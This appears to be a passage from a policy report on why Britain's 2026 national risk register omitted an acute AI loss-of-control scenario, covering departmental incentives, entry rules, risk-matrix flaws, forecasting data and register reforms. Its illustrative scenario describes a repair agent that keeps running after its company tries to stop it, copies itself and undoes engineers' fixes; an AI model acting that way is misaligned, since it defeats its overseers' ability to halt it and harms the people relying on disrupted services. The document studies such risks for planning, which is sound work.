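The same caution applies to the warning in NCSC's *Cyber chief* that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The register also assesses attacks over a two-year period, and it puts the chance of a serious cyber attack on water infrastructure at 5 to 25 per cent. The NCSC seems much more worried, but the two judgements are compatible if it expects some kind of attack and the register scores only a severe one.

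### From a chronic risk to a tipping point in 20 weeks

Officials published a register that treated AI as a long-term problem, and less than five months later the Prime Minister called it a danger close to a tipping point. Timing explains some of the difference. Burnham became prime minister in July, so officials had almost certainly done most of the work on the register before he arrived. The reports of agents breaking into other companies came afterwards. The institute also based part of its warning on developments "in recent months", which suggests its view had changed since the summer.

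But officials had discussed loss of control well before July. The government's science office had described it in 2023, the head of MI5 had raised it in October 2025, and the science department had scenarios for it by February 2026. Officials had enough material to write an acute entry that stated the uncertainty, even if they couldn't yet score the risk with confidence.

The public register is also designed to be updated infrequently. The last two editions came out 18 months apart, and the UK government page for the 2026 edition lists no update after 14 July. Officials can revise the classified NSRA several times a year, so they may have added an AI scenario since then. Planners outside government would learn about it only from a new public edition or from a colleague with access to the NSRA.

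A deliberate division of labour explains the rest at least as well. Jarvis had presented the science department's register as the place for the full range of AI risks, including loss of control. Emergency planners can't do much to stop a company from building a system that improves itself. Ministers, regulators and the AI Security Institute might be able to, through law, testing and international agreements, which are the tools Burnham chose. A risk can be both chronic and urgent, as climate change is, so his warning doesn't by itself show that the chronic label was wrong.

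The division works less well once prevention fails. Burnham spoke of a tipping point, which the Dutch analysts' definition of a latent threat includes but the British definition of a chronic risk does not. Past that point, somebody has to warn hospitals, isolate networks and decide whether to shut down a data centre that other services depend on. The register exists for this kind of emergency planning. If officials had divided the whole job in advance, they would already have had a plan for serious incidents with AI agents, but in October the NCSC and the institute were still looking at how to respond to them.

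The public evidence therefore points to both explanations. Officials seem to have made a reasonable choice to leave prevention to AI specialists, but they had not finished deciding who would handle an emergency, and the slow publication cycle kept that gap in place. This is an inference, because the NSRA and the science department's register could contain unpublished arrangements.

Responsibility for AI also shifted during the year. In March Narayan answered for the science department. By September Onwurah was writing to him at both the Cabinet Office and a department for business, innovation, science and trade. These documents don't make clear which of the two now keeps the AI risk register. The new Cabinet committee could settle disputes between ministries, but it would still need officials to write the scenarios and run the exercises. If no ministry has the lead when an emergency starts,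 the Cabinet Office has to advise the Prime Minister on which one should take it. In an incident that moves as fast as the government expects, that decision would take time the responders need.

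## Why officials leave out unlikely, severe or awkward scenarios

British officials had described loss of control of AI in print by 2023, but the 2026 register had no entry for it. That could happen without anyone hiding the danger. Officials have to find money, follow rules about what a register can include, protect their reputations and serve ministers who face elections, and any of these pressures can keep a scenario off a list. Most of the evidence for these pressures comes from floods, wars and pandemics, so applying it to AI is usually an inference.

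### The department that names a risk has to deal with it

A lead department has to find the money for its plans. In January 2026 Darren Jones told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (2026) that departments do the work on resilience and "bid for the funding" in the spending review, in which the Treasury sets budgets for several years. A department that proposes adding a catastrophe to the register is offering to do more work with no guarantee of more money. If the catastrophe happens, MPs will ask why the department didn't prepare for something it had predicted.

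AI adds a second conflict, because the science department has both promoted the AI industry and studied its dangers. A scenario in which AI causes a national emergency makes the technology look bad. When the evidence is thin, an official who has been working to attract investment in data centres may sincerely judge that scenario too speculative to include.

The record only partly fits this explanation. The science department wrote loss-of-control scenarios for its own AI register, so neither the cost nor its role in promoting AI stopped it from describing the danger there. In December 2025, when asked who the department's chief risk officer for national security was, Narayan didn't name anyone. He told Parliament that officials regularly report national security risks to the department's senior leaders, and that an audit and risk committee then scrutinises them. If the incentives did any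 harm, it was probably at the next step, when the department decided whether to propose its scenarios for the NSRA. The government has published nothing about that decision.

The argument about money has also weakened. For the 2025 spending review, Jones asked the National Security Secretariat, a team in the Cabinet Office, to coordinate a joint national security bid, so departments no longer make the case for funding entirely alone.

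A staff shortage could produce the same omission. The official who ran the assessments before Covid-19 gave that reason for not writing more pandemic scenarios. Dutch analysts can write about a risk before any ministry takes responsibility for it, but they didn't produce an AI scenario in 2022 either.

### What voters reward

A minister who expects no credit for preparation has little reason to look for new dangers. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters give that credit. They matched the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties with federal spending and disaster damage in the three years before each vote. They compared each county with itself over time and removed changes common to the whole country in a given year, so that a rich county or a popular president wouldn't distort the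 result.

When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a head, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning, brought no measurable gain. The top of the 95 per cent range for its effect is only about a seventh of the estimate for relief.

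Preparedness was nevertheless very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of it prevented about $7 of damage over the next election cycle and about $15 in the long run, after allowing for interest and wear. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. (The $15 is an average for past projects. If officials had already chosen the most urgent ones, the next dollar would have bought less.)

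They also looked for the reason voters ignored preparedness projects. Voters did so even when one president had started and finished a project, so confusion about who deserved the credit probably wasn't the main cause. Voters didn't reward larger projects either. Among relief programmes, they rewarded only direct payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not shared benefits such as clearing debris. Preparing for an AI emergency would provide almost entirely shared benefits.

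Later research disputes the idea that voters don't want disaster prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) ran two national surveys and found that a large majority of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures.

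Gilens and colleagues describe other studies with similar findings. In one, people divided $100 million between disaster preparation and relief, and the median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparation. In another, state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

Both sets of findings could be right, since voters may want prevention but never learn which politician funded it. In that case, politicians neglect prevention partly because they misjudge the public. Surveys also have a weakness, because supporting prevention in a questionnaire is easier than choosing a president on that basis.

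None of this research covers AI, Britain or the contents of a risk register. A new entry takes little effort to write and few voters would notice it, so electoral incentives explain a small budget better than they explain a missing scenario.

### Entry rules that favour events with a record

Officials can also leave out a risk by following the rules. The older NSRA guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry let departments propose a new risk on the basis of past emergencies, exercises, new research or a change in the country's vulnerability. So a technology could qualify before it had caused a disaster.

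A risk could be set aside for lack of evidence, or because its description was "so specific" that assessors couldn't complete parts of the form. Together, these grounds would have made it hard to write an acceptable AI scenario. A general account of AI escaping human control gives assessors little to measure, while a detailed story about one agent at one cloud company might be too specific.

The absence of past disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a disaster is the same every year, it could be as high as 26 per cent a year and still be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level, with ten years without one. To show from the record alone that the chance is below 1 in 100,000 a year, officials would need about 300,000 years without a disaster. So when there is no record of past disasters, whether a risk is included depends on who has to prove the case, and the guidance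 put that burden on whoever wanted to add the risk.

The register's history fits this account. Officials added volcanic eruptions after the 2010 ash cloud and a digital resilience failure after the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. But we would see the same pattern if ministers simply focused on recent emergencies, regardless of the rules.

The rules made it easier to include unprecedented attacks, such as one with an improvised nuclear device, because officials could rely on evidence of intent and capability. The bias is therefore mainly against including accidents with new technology, including loss of control of advanced AI.

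The choice of experts may have made the problem worse. The review groups listed in the guidance covered subjects such as cyber security, natural hazards, economics and human behaviour, but not emerging technology. An AI scenario would probably have gone to the cyber group, whose members could easily have seen it as another kind of computer attack.

### The cost of a false alarm

An official who warns about an unlikely event will usually look wrong. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and the responsible official serves for three years. There is a 97 per cent chance that nothing happens in that time, in which case any money spent on preparation will look wasted. If the official says nothing and the disaster eventually happens, a successor will probably have to explain the failure.

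In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) studied this fear in ten experiments with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a deadly new virus within three years and could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Their willingness to warn society averaged 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7 if they could do so anonymously, and 4.56 if they had to give their names.

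Elected local policymakers in the United States were more eager to stay anonymous when warning of a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million than of a 99 per cent chance of losing $1 million, although the expected losses are about the same. Similarly, a sample of 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likelier, moderate one. Their fear has some basis, since judges and lawyers in another experiment thought a warning was less justified when the danger hadn't come true.

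The effects were modest, though, and participants were only imagining the situation. In the virus experiment, average willingness to warn was above the midpoint even among participants whose names were attached, so most of them were probably more willing than unwilling. Officials who contribute to a classified assessment don't sign it publicly, so their position is closer to that of the anonymous participants.

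Another experiment casts some doubt on the idea that people especially fear false alarms. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked what people would pay for warnings of varying accuracy. When the event was unlikely, participants didn't reduce their offers enough as false alarms became more costly. They seemed to treat false alarms and missed events as the same kind of mistake. But participants were buying warnings, and people who issue them also have their reputations at stake.

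Caution about false alarms can also be reasonable. In 2009 the World Health Organization was right that swine flu would spread, but it was slow to recognise and explain that the virus was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted.

Fear of being wrong can also make the list of risks longer. Blagden (2018), in *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*, identified nine limitations in the risk assessment behind Britain's security strategies, while accepting that weighing severity against likelihood is useful. He later told the Lords' Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021) that governments that don't want to be proven wrong add entries or widen categories. His example was "instability overseas", from 2015, which could mean almost anything. "Terrorism" likewise covered both the murder of one soldier and an attack far worse than 9/11.

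A broad category can hide a severe scenario without formally leaving it out. Britain's entry on AI as a chronic risk does this, because a reader could reasonably assume that it deals with loss of control.

### Whether officials heard a usable warning

Explanations based on incentives assume that officials received a clear warning and had a reason to ignore it. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, question that assumption for wars and mass atrocities. They argue that researchers have put too much weight on political will and have assumed that the warnings were sound. They want to distinguish signs that something may happen from actual warnings.

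*Warning about war*, the larger study by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, covers the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations, and examines warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They argue that whether a warning persuades people depends on the kind of conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the person warning and the person listening. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* (2019), Meyer began by wondering whether the many warnings that leaders are often said to ignore had really been that good.

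By this standard, the British science office gave more of a sign than a warning in 2023, because a minister couldn't tell what to do, or by when, from its finding that nobody could rule out a threat to human existence. The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham was much closer to a warning, and it came from the government's own specialists. He responded in public the next day. One case can't confirm the theory, and by then he also faced a series of AI-assisted attacks, but the case suggests that the source and form of a warning matter.

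Even when nobody is trying to suppress a warning, a well-described danger can lead to no decision because nobody has a duty to act on it. Suzanne Raine, who lectures at Cambridge, told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that terrorism analysts can raise a formal alert that somebody has to respond to, but that most other national security risks had no equivalent. Elsewhere in government, she said, "people are writing papers and sending them to each other".

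### Scenarios that embarrass an ally or a supplier

Foreign governments can also read a public register. Blagden told the Select Committee that the 2010 security risk assessment named no hostile countries. He said that naming a powerful state as anything but a partner would have had political consequences, and that events in Ukraine then shocked Whitehall. By 2015 the government named Russia as a threat but still presented China simply as a commercial partner, although parts of the government knew better. The missing names are easy to check, but the motive is Blagden's interpretation, which is convincing.

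A newer dispute concerns technology that Britain buys from abroad. On 22 April 2026 Berry (2026) and three other MPs wrote to Jones and two committee chairs that the register had entries for cyber attacks by foreign powers, but none for a foreign government using its own laws to make a supplier cut off or interfere with a service. They thought this plausible because Britain had already acted on similar fears about the Chinese company Huawei. Their references cover both American and Chinese law.

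Berry and the other MPs expected officials to reply that the cyber attack entries already covered the danger, and argued that it needs a different remedy. After an ordinary cyber attack, a hospital can switch to a backup from the same supplier or from another supplier in the same country. If that country's government has imposed sanctions, the backup has to come from another country. Partly for this reason, France was moving senior civil servants to software under its own control, and the German armed forces were adopting an open-source office system.

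They also objected that the register treats reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies as chronic problems, when a threat to cut off a service is "a specific and acute risk". They asked the government to add this threat to the register and to lead a national debate on digital dependence.

Ministers don't appear to have published a direct reply. DIGIT, a technology news site, quotes a separate letter in which Narayan told Onwurah that the government continually reviews dependencies in its critical technology supply chains. Onwurah had asked in *CO to Kinishka Narayan Technology Sovereignty* whether ministers or officials had discussed with Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir how American laws affect British data. The official answer, *Dame Chi Onwurah Tech Sovereignty Letter Response*, lists controls on investment, telecoms security and public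 procurement. These could reduce dependence over time, but they aren't a plan for what to do if a supplier stops service.

When an MP asked Jones in January whether Britain was "derisking" its relationship with the United States, he told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that he didn't accept the premise, and he called the US a reliable partner. Publishing a scenario in which Washington orders American companies to cut Britain off would then be politically awkward. But no public document shows that officials left the scenario out for that reason, and the MPs don't accuse them of this in their letter. Officials may have thought the cyber entries were enough, or they may have put the scenario in the classified assessment. Judging by their titles, none of the entries announced as new in July covers it.

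An AI scenario could be similarly awkward because it might embarrass companies whose investment Britain wants. But this explanation has become much weaker since ministers began discussing loss of control in public in the autumn of 2026.

### What a missing public entry can prove

A scenario's absence from the public register is stronger evidence that it is also absent from the NSRA if officials usually publish what the NSRA contains. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the NSRA contains an acute AI scenario. If officials would publish such a scenario nine times out of ten, its absence from the public register cuts that chance to about 9 per cent. If they would publish it only half the time, the chance falls to about 33 per cent.

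Since 2023 the public register has followed the NSRA closely, which supports the lower figure. But an AI scenario might describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, and the public list can lag behind the NSRA, as it did with the cyber attack on police systems. The publication rate for this kind of scenario is unknown. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister said the government had not assessed Britain's overall resilience to the loss of digital services, but did assess the most significant risks to digital infrastructure in the NSRA and published a summary. Outsiders can't tell from the summary which scenarios the full assessment contains.

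Some secrecy is justified. Blagden told the Select Committee that nobody should publish instructions for hacking a nuclear power station, but he wanted the register itself to stay public so that people could debate it. Berry and the other MPs similarly accepted that parts of the chronic-risk analysis, but not all of it, might need to stay secret. They pointed out that France, Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands had discussed their dependence on foreign technology openly.

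Secrecy can also contribute to omissions, because fewer outsiders can notice what is missing. This effect is hard to measure because secrecy also hides the evidence.

### When leaving a scenario out is the right decision

A list of every conceivable disaster would be useless to planners. The guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls the NSRA "pragmatically selective", and its steering group had to consider what each new scenario would mean for contingency planning. Answering as a Cabinet Office minister, Oppong-Asare (2024) also said in *Parliamentary Written Question* that officials choose the scenarios most appropriate for preparing the country. On this view, even a serious loss-of-control scenario would belong in the register only if reading about it led a hospital manager or council planner to do something differently.

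Simon Harwood of Cranfield University gave the Select Committee the example of satellite navigation, which also supplies the time signals that stock exchanges and cash machines rely on. A hostile weapon or a solar storm could knock out the satellites, with the same effect on Britain. He thought that listing the two causes separately distracted people from that shared effect. An AI entry could distract them in the same way, since a hospital needs the same generators whatever causes a blackout.

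There is also a strong case against scoring a risk when nobody can estimate its likelihood. If experts' estimates for an AI disaster range from 0.1 per cent to near certainty over five years, they cover all five bands on the British scale, and any score would be arbitrary. A low score could falsely reassure people, as happened before Covid-19, while a high one could take money from pandemic flu, where planners know what to buy. Shephard Media's *UK threat assessment ‘flawed’* reports a broader criticism by the Commons Defence Committee, which objected that the method behind the security strategy assumed anyone could reliably predict which threats would become real.

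For the most extreme scenarios, the case for leaving them out of emergency plans gets stronger as the harm gets worse. If AI killed most of the population or took permanent control, a local resilience forum could do little. Money for that danger should go to the people who can help prevent it by testing models and writing the law. It therefore makes sense to leave human extinction out of an emergency planning document, provided that somebody else is responsible for preventing it.

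These arguments are weaker for a smaller emergency, such as an AI agent that disrupts services for a week while engineers try to stop it. Generators would keep the hospital running, but officials would still have to decide who may order a data centre to shut down and which engineers should go in. The government said in October 2026 that responding to such an incident would take new expertise and capabilities, so including the scenario would change a plan. The MPs' point about backups also applies, because two emergencies that do the same damage can need different remedies.

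Uncertainty about a scenario's likelihood is also a better reason to leave out its score than to leave out the scenario. The older guidance didn't make that distinction. The defence justifies an omission only if somebody considered the scenario. If no department ever proposed an AI scenario, nobody weighed whether it would change a plan.

### How much suppression anyone has documented

In a commentary on the 2020 register, Raine distinguishes an analytical failure from a choice. Suppression would be one such choice, in which someone with authority blocks a scenario because it is embarrassing, not because the evidence is weak or because including it would leave the plan unchanged.

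No known public document shows a British official doing this to an AI scenario, but there are accusations about related subjects. In Open Rights Group's *MPs call for publication of secret documents that outline chronic risks*, the group's director, Jim Killock, says people in government know that dependence on foreign companies is a security risk but are keeping the details from the public. The government has withheld its detailed analysis, but that doesn't show why it did so.

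The closest American case is the closure of the intelligence group that had written about "runaway AI". The decision is documented, but there is no sign that AI was the reason.

The omissions are well documented, including the one in the chronic risks analysis. They could result from suppression, but also from caution, poor coordination or a belief that the subject belonged elsewhere. The Covid-19 inquiry had access to the classified assessments and attributed part of the failure to groupthink, which is a reason not to assume suppression.

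The explanations based on ownership, elections and diplomacy are still inferences when applied to AI. The evidence on reputation is slightly more direct, because Caviola and colleagues asked AI researchers about AI risks, but those researchers don't write government registers. The entry rules are the best documented cause, because officials wrote them down. But the detailed guidance comes from an older edition, and nobody has published an example of an AI proposal that failed to meet the rules.

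## Which register designs bring new technological catastrophes into view

Even if officials relaxed the entry rules, they would still have to score any scenario they admitted, and the choice of time period or scale can affect the score as much as the evidence does.

### An invented AI emergency on the British scales

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to repair faults on its customers' computers, and the agent keeps working after the company tries to stop it. For ten days it copies itself onto customers' systems and undoes the engineers' repairs. Pharmacies can't see prescriptions and many shops can't take cards. About 300 people die because treatment comes too late, and the cost is £5 billion. Both figures score 4 for impact on the published British thresholds.

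Suppose also that the chance of this is 0.3 per cent a year. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good evidence for the last one.

| Period | Chance at a constant 0.3 per cent a year | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.6 per cent | 2 |
| 5 years | 1.5 per cent | 3 |
| 25 years | 7.2 per cent | 4 |

British officials assess attacks over two years and accidents over five, so the agent would score 2 if a criminal released it and 3 if it escaped by accident, even with the same harm and yearly chance. An AI accident could become more likely as quickly as any attack, but moving it to the two-year group for that reason would lower its score.

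Assessing every risk in the register over 25 years wouldn't help much, because floods and storms would score higher too. Any risk with more than about a 5.6 per cent chance over five years would reach the top band, so almost everything that now scores 4 would score 5.

A longer period is more useful when the yearly chance is changing. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every year, the five-year chance is 3.1 per cent, a score of 3. An official who assumed the yearly chance would stay at 0.1 per cent would get 0.5 per cent, a score of 2. A reassessment two years later, when the yearly chance had reached 0.4 per cent, would give a five-year chance of about 12 per cent, a score of 4.

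In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that in the AI Security Institute's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well above that trend. Nobody knows whether the chance of an AI emergency is also doubling. It may not rise at the same pace, because companies could improve their safeguards or give agents less access. But it would be odd to assume that the chance stays constant when the technology is changing this fast.

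### What the top of the impact scale hides

The UK Government's 2025 register gives any scenario with more than 1,000 deaths the top score of 5 for deaths. A hypothetical disaster that would kill 2,000 people and has a 10 per cent chance of happening within five years therefore gets the same score for deaths as one that would kill 2 million and has a 0.15 per cent chance. The smaller disaster scores 4 for likelihood and the larger one scores 1, so the smaller one looks more serious on the grid.

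Multiplying the deaths by the chance reverses the order, giving 200 expected deaths for the smaller disaster and 3,000 for the larger one.

Officials could fix this by extending the scale. Each British threshold for deaths is five times the one below it. If they continued that pattern, 2,000 deaths would stay at level 5, while 2 million deaths and the register's pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths, would both be at level 9.

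The problem extends beyond Britain. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of grids that set priorities by likelihood and severity. He found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent. It can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. When the severe risks are also the rare ones, as is mostly true of disasters, a grid can be "worse than useless", leading to decisions that are worse than random.

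Cox wrote about what grids can do in principle and didn't show that British officials misuse theirs. A minister who sees only the grid is more likely to be misled than one who reads the full pandemic entry, which gives the death toll.

Better design makes risk matrices somewhat easier to understand. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people. When a matrix's scales rose in multiples, labels that made this clear helped people understand it. Making the cells grow in size, as Britain does, seemed to help a little. However, matrices weren't always better than plain text.

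### How much the ranking depends on assumptions

Officials also make choices that affect the ranking before they look at any evidence. Boyd and Wilson (*Risk Analysis*, 2023) compared six hypothetical risks by expected deaths. They varied the severity of the scenario, the period (one year or 50), the discount on future harm (none or 3 per cent a year) and the decision rule. These choices changed the order of the risks in seven of eight analyses. In one example, three risks were close together in the top corner of the grid, although one had 20 times the expected deaths of another.

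Boyd and Wilson also examined five national risk assessments and found few, if any, global catastrophes. Norwegian officials mentioned in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but did not discuss the global effects.

Their boldest claim is that several threats to human existence have higher expected deaths than all the usual natural hazards combined, even counting only people alive today and only the next year. If so, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would make these threats a priority without any argument about future generations.

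The arithmetic gives the right answer if the probabilities are right. A one in a million chance each year of killing everyone in Britain gives about 67 expected deaths a year. But an official who puts the chance at one in a billion gets 0.067, and no historical record can show which estimate is closer to the truth.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction through AI is so unlike anything in the past that nobody can work out the odds from earlier cases. They think past breakthroughs and catastrophes can still offer qualitative insights, but that probability estimates lack the justification needed for policymaking.

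Beard, Rowe and Fox were less dismissive. They reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of existential hazard and found no single best method of estimation, though some suited particular purposes better than others.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection seems right when the question is whether to rank extinction above floods. It is less convincing for the runaway repair agent, which has much more in common with past events, including the CrowdStrike outage and the AI incidents of summer 2026. An estimate for it would still be rough, but officials could start from those events.

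### What a forecasting tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how far informed people can disagree. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to estimate the chances of various catastrophes. Participants made their own forecasts, then spent months debating them in teams. These were the median estimates for AI.

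| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years | 12 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| AI causes human extinction | 3 per cent | 0.38 per cent |

The months of argument did little to close the gap.

These figures convert roughly to the British scale. Spread evenly over 78 years, the experts' 12 per cent comes to about 0.8 per cent over any five years, a score of 2, and the superforecasters' 2.1 per cent comes to about 0.14 per cent, a score of 1. Estimates that differ almost sixfold would therefore be one column apart. Even the superforecasters' figure is more than 20 times the older British entry threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year. But an even spread probably overstates the chance in the early years, since many participants may have expected the danger to come later.

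In 2025 the institute scored the short-term forecasts that could by then be checked. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, and the experts in about 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw, so we can't conclude that the more worried group is also right about catastrophe. But the results show that people with excellent general forecasting records can underestimate how fast AI advances, which is a good reason for repeating the questions often when a register relies on such a panel.

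### Eleven ways to change a register

Governments or researchers have tried most of the possible remedies somewhere. No known experiment compares register designs on how well they pick up new dangers, and Sutherland and colleagues tested only how well people understand a grid. The evidence for the designs below therefore comes from comparisons or expert opinion, and countries with different registers also differ in many other ways.

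| Design | Main cost | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer horizon | Vaguer scenarios, and scores that bunch at the top | The United States, over 30 years |
| Several scenarios per risk | Staff time | Britain, for floods and power cuts |
| Uncapped impact scale | The least certain numbers can dominate | No known national register |
| Stated uncertainty | Less guidance for planners | Britain, with lines around each dot |
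| Watch list with no likelihood threshold | A long list that nobody acts on | Switzerland and the Netherlands |
| Independent scorers | Less knowledge of how services run | The Netherlands |
| Structured expert judgement | A lot of experts' time | Volcanologists on Montserrat |
| Named owner | Extra work and blame for one ministry | Britain and Ireland |
| Legal duty | Slow cycles, and compliance on paper | The United States and the European Union |
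| Publication | Possible help to attackers, and embarrassment | Britain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Canada |
| Updates triggered by tests or incidents | False alarms and constant revision | Britain, after incidents only |

### Getting the scenario written

Scenarios have to be written before they can be scored, so for a new technology the steps before scoring matter most. The older British rules applied the same likelihood threshold to every accident, however bad. The philosopher Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

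A fixed threshold violates that principle. An accident that would kill 1,000 people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year would just qualify. One that would kill a million people and has a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance would not, although its expected deaths are 500 times higher.

Officials could lower the likelihood threshold for more harmful risks, but they can't tell whether a technology with no track record has a 1 in 100,000 or a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A watch list with no likelihood threshold is more practical. Britain had a similar list of risks "under review", but the guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry only earmarked them for "future review". Each entry on a watch list should have a review date and a note of what evidence would move it onto the register.

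Britain already has a watch list for AI. According to the OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks*, the science department set up its Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023, and one of the team's main jobs is to maintain the government's AI risk register. Specialists had therefore kept an AI register for well over two years when the national register of July 2026 came out without an AI event. Someone still had to turn a risk on the AI register into an entry in the national one.

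A named owner could do that, but ministries have reasons to avoid the job. In an OECD comparison of Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States, based partly on interviews, an American official said leaders may be reluctant to accept new responsibilities without matching resources. Ireland, like Britain, has lead departments, but it has no standard procedure for new risks that cut across several of them, so such a risk can end up with nobody accountable.

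Israel handles this problem better. Its National Emergency Management Authority gives ministries a common set of scenarios, and ministries must plan for risks that don't explicitly fall within their mandate. Britain could similarly require the health, energy and transport departments to say how they would cope with the runaway repair agent, even while ministers argued about which department was responsible for it. The drawback is that several departments would spend time on a scenario that may never happen.

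Independent scorers avoid the conflict of interest, and their work can influence government. The Dutch security coordinator, NCTV (2019), called independent analysts' 2016 risk profile an important foundation for its own analysis. But NCTV left resilience out of that analysis, and outsiders may not know how a hospital or power company would respond.

The Dutch system is independent but didn't produce an AI scenario, and the British science department's scenarios didn't reach the public register. Combining the two systems seems sensible. An independent team would write and score the scenario, and the Cabinet Office would then have to name an owner by a set date. This proposal is an inference from the comparison, and no government covered here is known to have tried it.

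A legal duty can make a reluctant government start, as the American law did, but it needs a deadline for every step. Under a 2013 decision described by the European Commission, countries in the EU's civil protection scheme must report every three years on their risk assessments, and on their main preparations for key cross-border risks and for unlikely but severe ones. That is still a long interval for AI, but much better than the American ten years.

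The Cabinet Office has asked for views on its coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which gives Britain a chance to add such a duty. A useful clause would require an assessment of severe risks from new technology, including accidents, and would also set deadlines for the plan and the exercise. Officials could still comply by producing a cursory document, so Parliament would need to see at least a summary.

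### Scoring without false precision

Once a scenario exists, the easiest way to improve it is to split it. The runaway repair agent could have one version that lasts ten days at a single company and another that spreads to several suppliers and lasts two months. A single worst case would have to average the two or leave one out, and planners would lose information they need either way. Britain already splits flooding into coastal, river and surface water flooding. Splitting makes more work for the risk's owner.

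Officials could also show that a risk is rising without a 25-year score, by keeping the five-year period and asking the risk's owner for the chance in the first year and in the fifth. For the doubling example, those answers would be 0.1 and 1.6 per cent. This would add one line to the form, and a minister would see the increase at once. A longer outlook is still useful for anything that takes decades to build, such as a flood barrier. Boyd and Wilson report that Kevin Kohler, in his study of national assessments, notes a European Commission recommendation to look at least 25 to 35 years ahead.

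The value of an uncapped impact scale is harder to judge. Kohler found that only the Swiss and Dutch scales had top categories roughly as severe as Covid-19, and even those would put Covid-19 and a worse pandemic in the same category. When Boyd and Wilson applied the Swiss method in a workshop on how a nuclear war would affect a non-combatant country, they found the top categories "seriously inadequate". But with no upper limit, one person's guess about a million deaths could outweigh good evidence about a thousand. Adding a few levels would capture most of the benefit of removing the cap, as long as officials also showed how uncertain each estimate was.

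Uncertainty about likelihood is a poor reason to treat AI as a special case, because registers already contain some very uncertain estimates. Kohler's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks* (CSS, 2023) compared how nine European countries and the insurer Swiss Re assessed five shared dangers, including pandemics and volcanoes. The estimates differed noticeably even though the countries face related hazards.

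Boyd and Wilson, describing Kohler's study, report that Swiss assessors put the annual chance of a certain severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015, then at 1 in 1,700 in 2020 after a new mathematical analysis. That change would have lowered the storm's score on the British scale from 4 to 2. Nobody suggested removing solar storms from the register, so an AI entry with an equally wide range of estimates should also be acceptable.

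Structured expert judgement could make such a range less arbitrary. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's version, experts first estimate ranges for quantities in their field that the organisers know or soon will. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges were narrow and reliable. Volcanologists used this method on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in the 1990s, when officials had to decide whether people could safely stay near an active volcano.

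For AI, the test questions could cover how models will perform over the next six months. But they may be less useful for judging forecasts of catastrophe, because accuracy on short-term questions in the forecasting tournament did little to show who was right about it. The method would work better for narrower questions, such as how long engineers would take to remove an agent that had spread to 50 companies. Officials could also check those answers in an exercise.

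### Publishing and updating the entry

Publishing a risk register lets outsiders notice what is missing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience pointed out that Britain's public register grew from 38 risks in 2020 to 89 in 2023. This expansion made it possible for the Centre to object to the missing AI entry. If Britain had kept the shorter list, an outsider would have assumed that many of the risks left off it were classified.

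Publication may also lead officials to tone down scenarios they expect the press to read, or not submit them at all. A reasonable compromise is to publish each scenario's title, scores and owner but keep the details of any weakness secret, so that local planners at least know what to ask about.

Britain moved to rolling updates partly because published entries soon go out of date, but the early results were modest. The UK Government listed 11 main changes between the editions of August 2023 and January 2025. Three changed a score, and none added a risk. The entry based on the CrowdStrike outage was published about two years after the outage.

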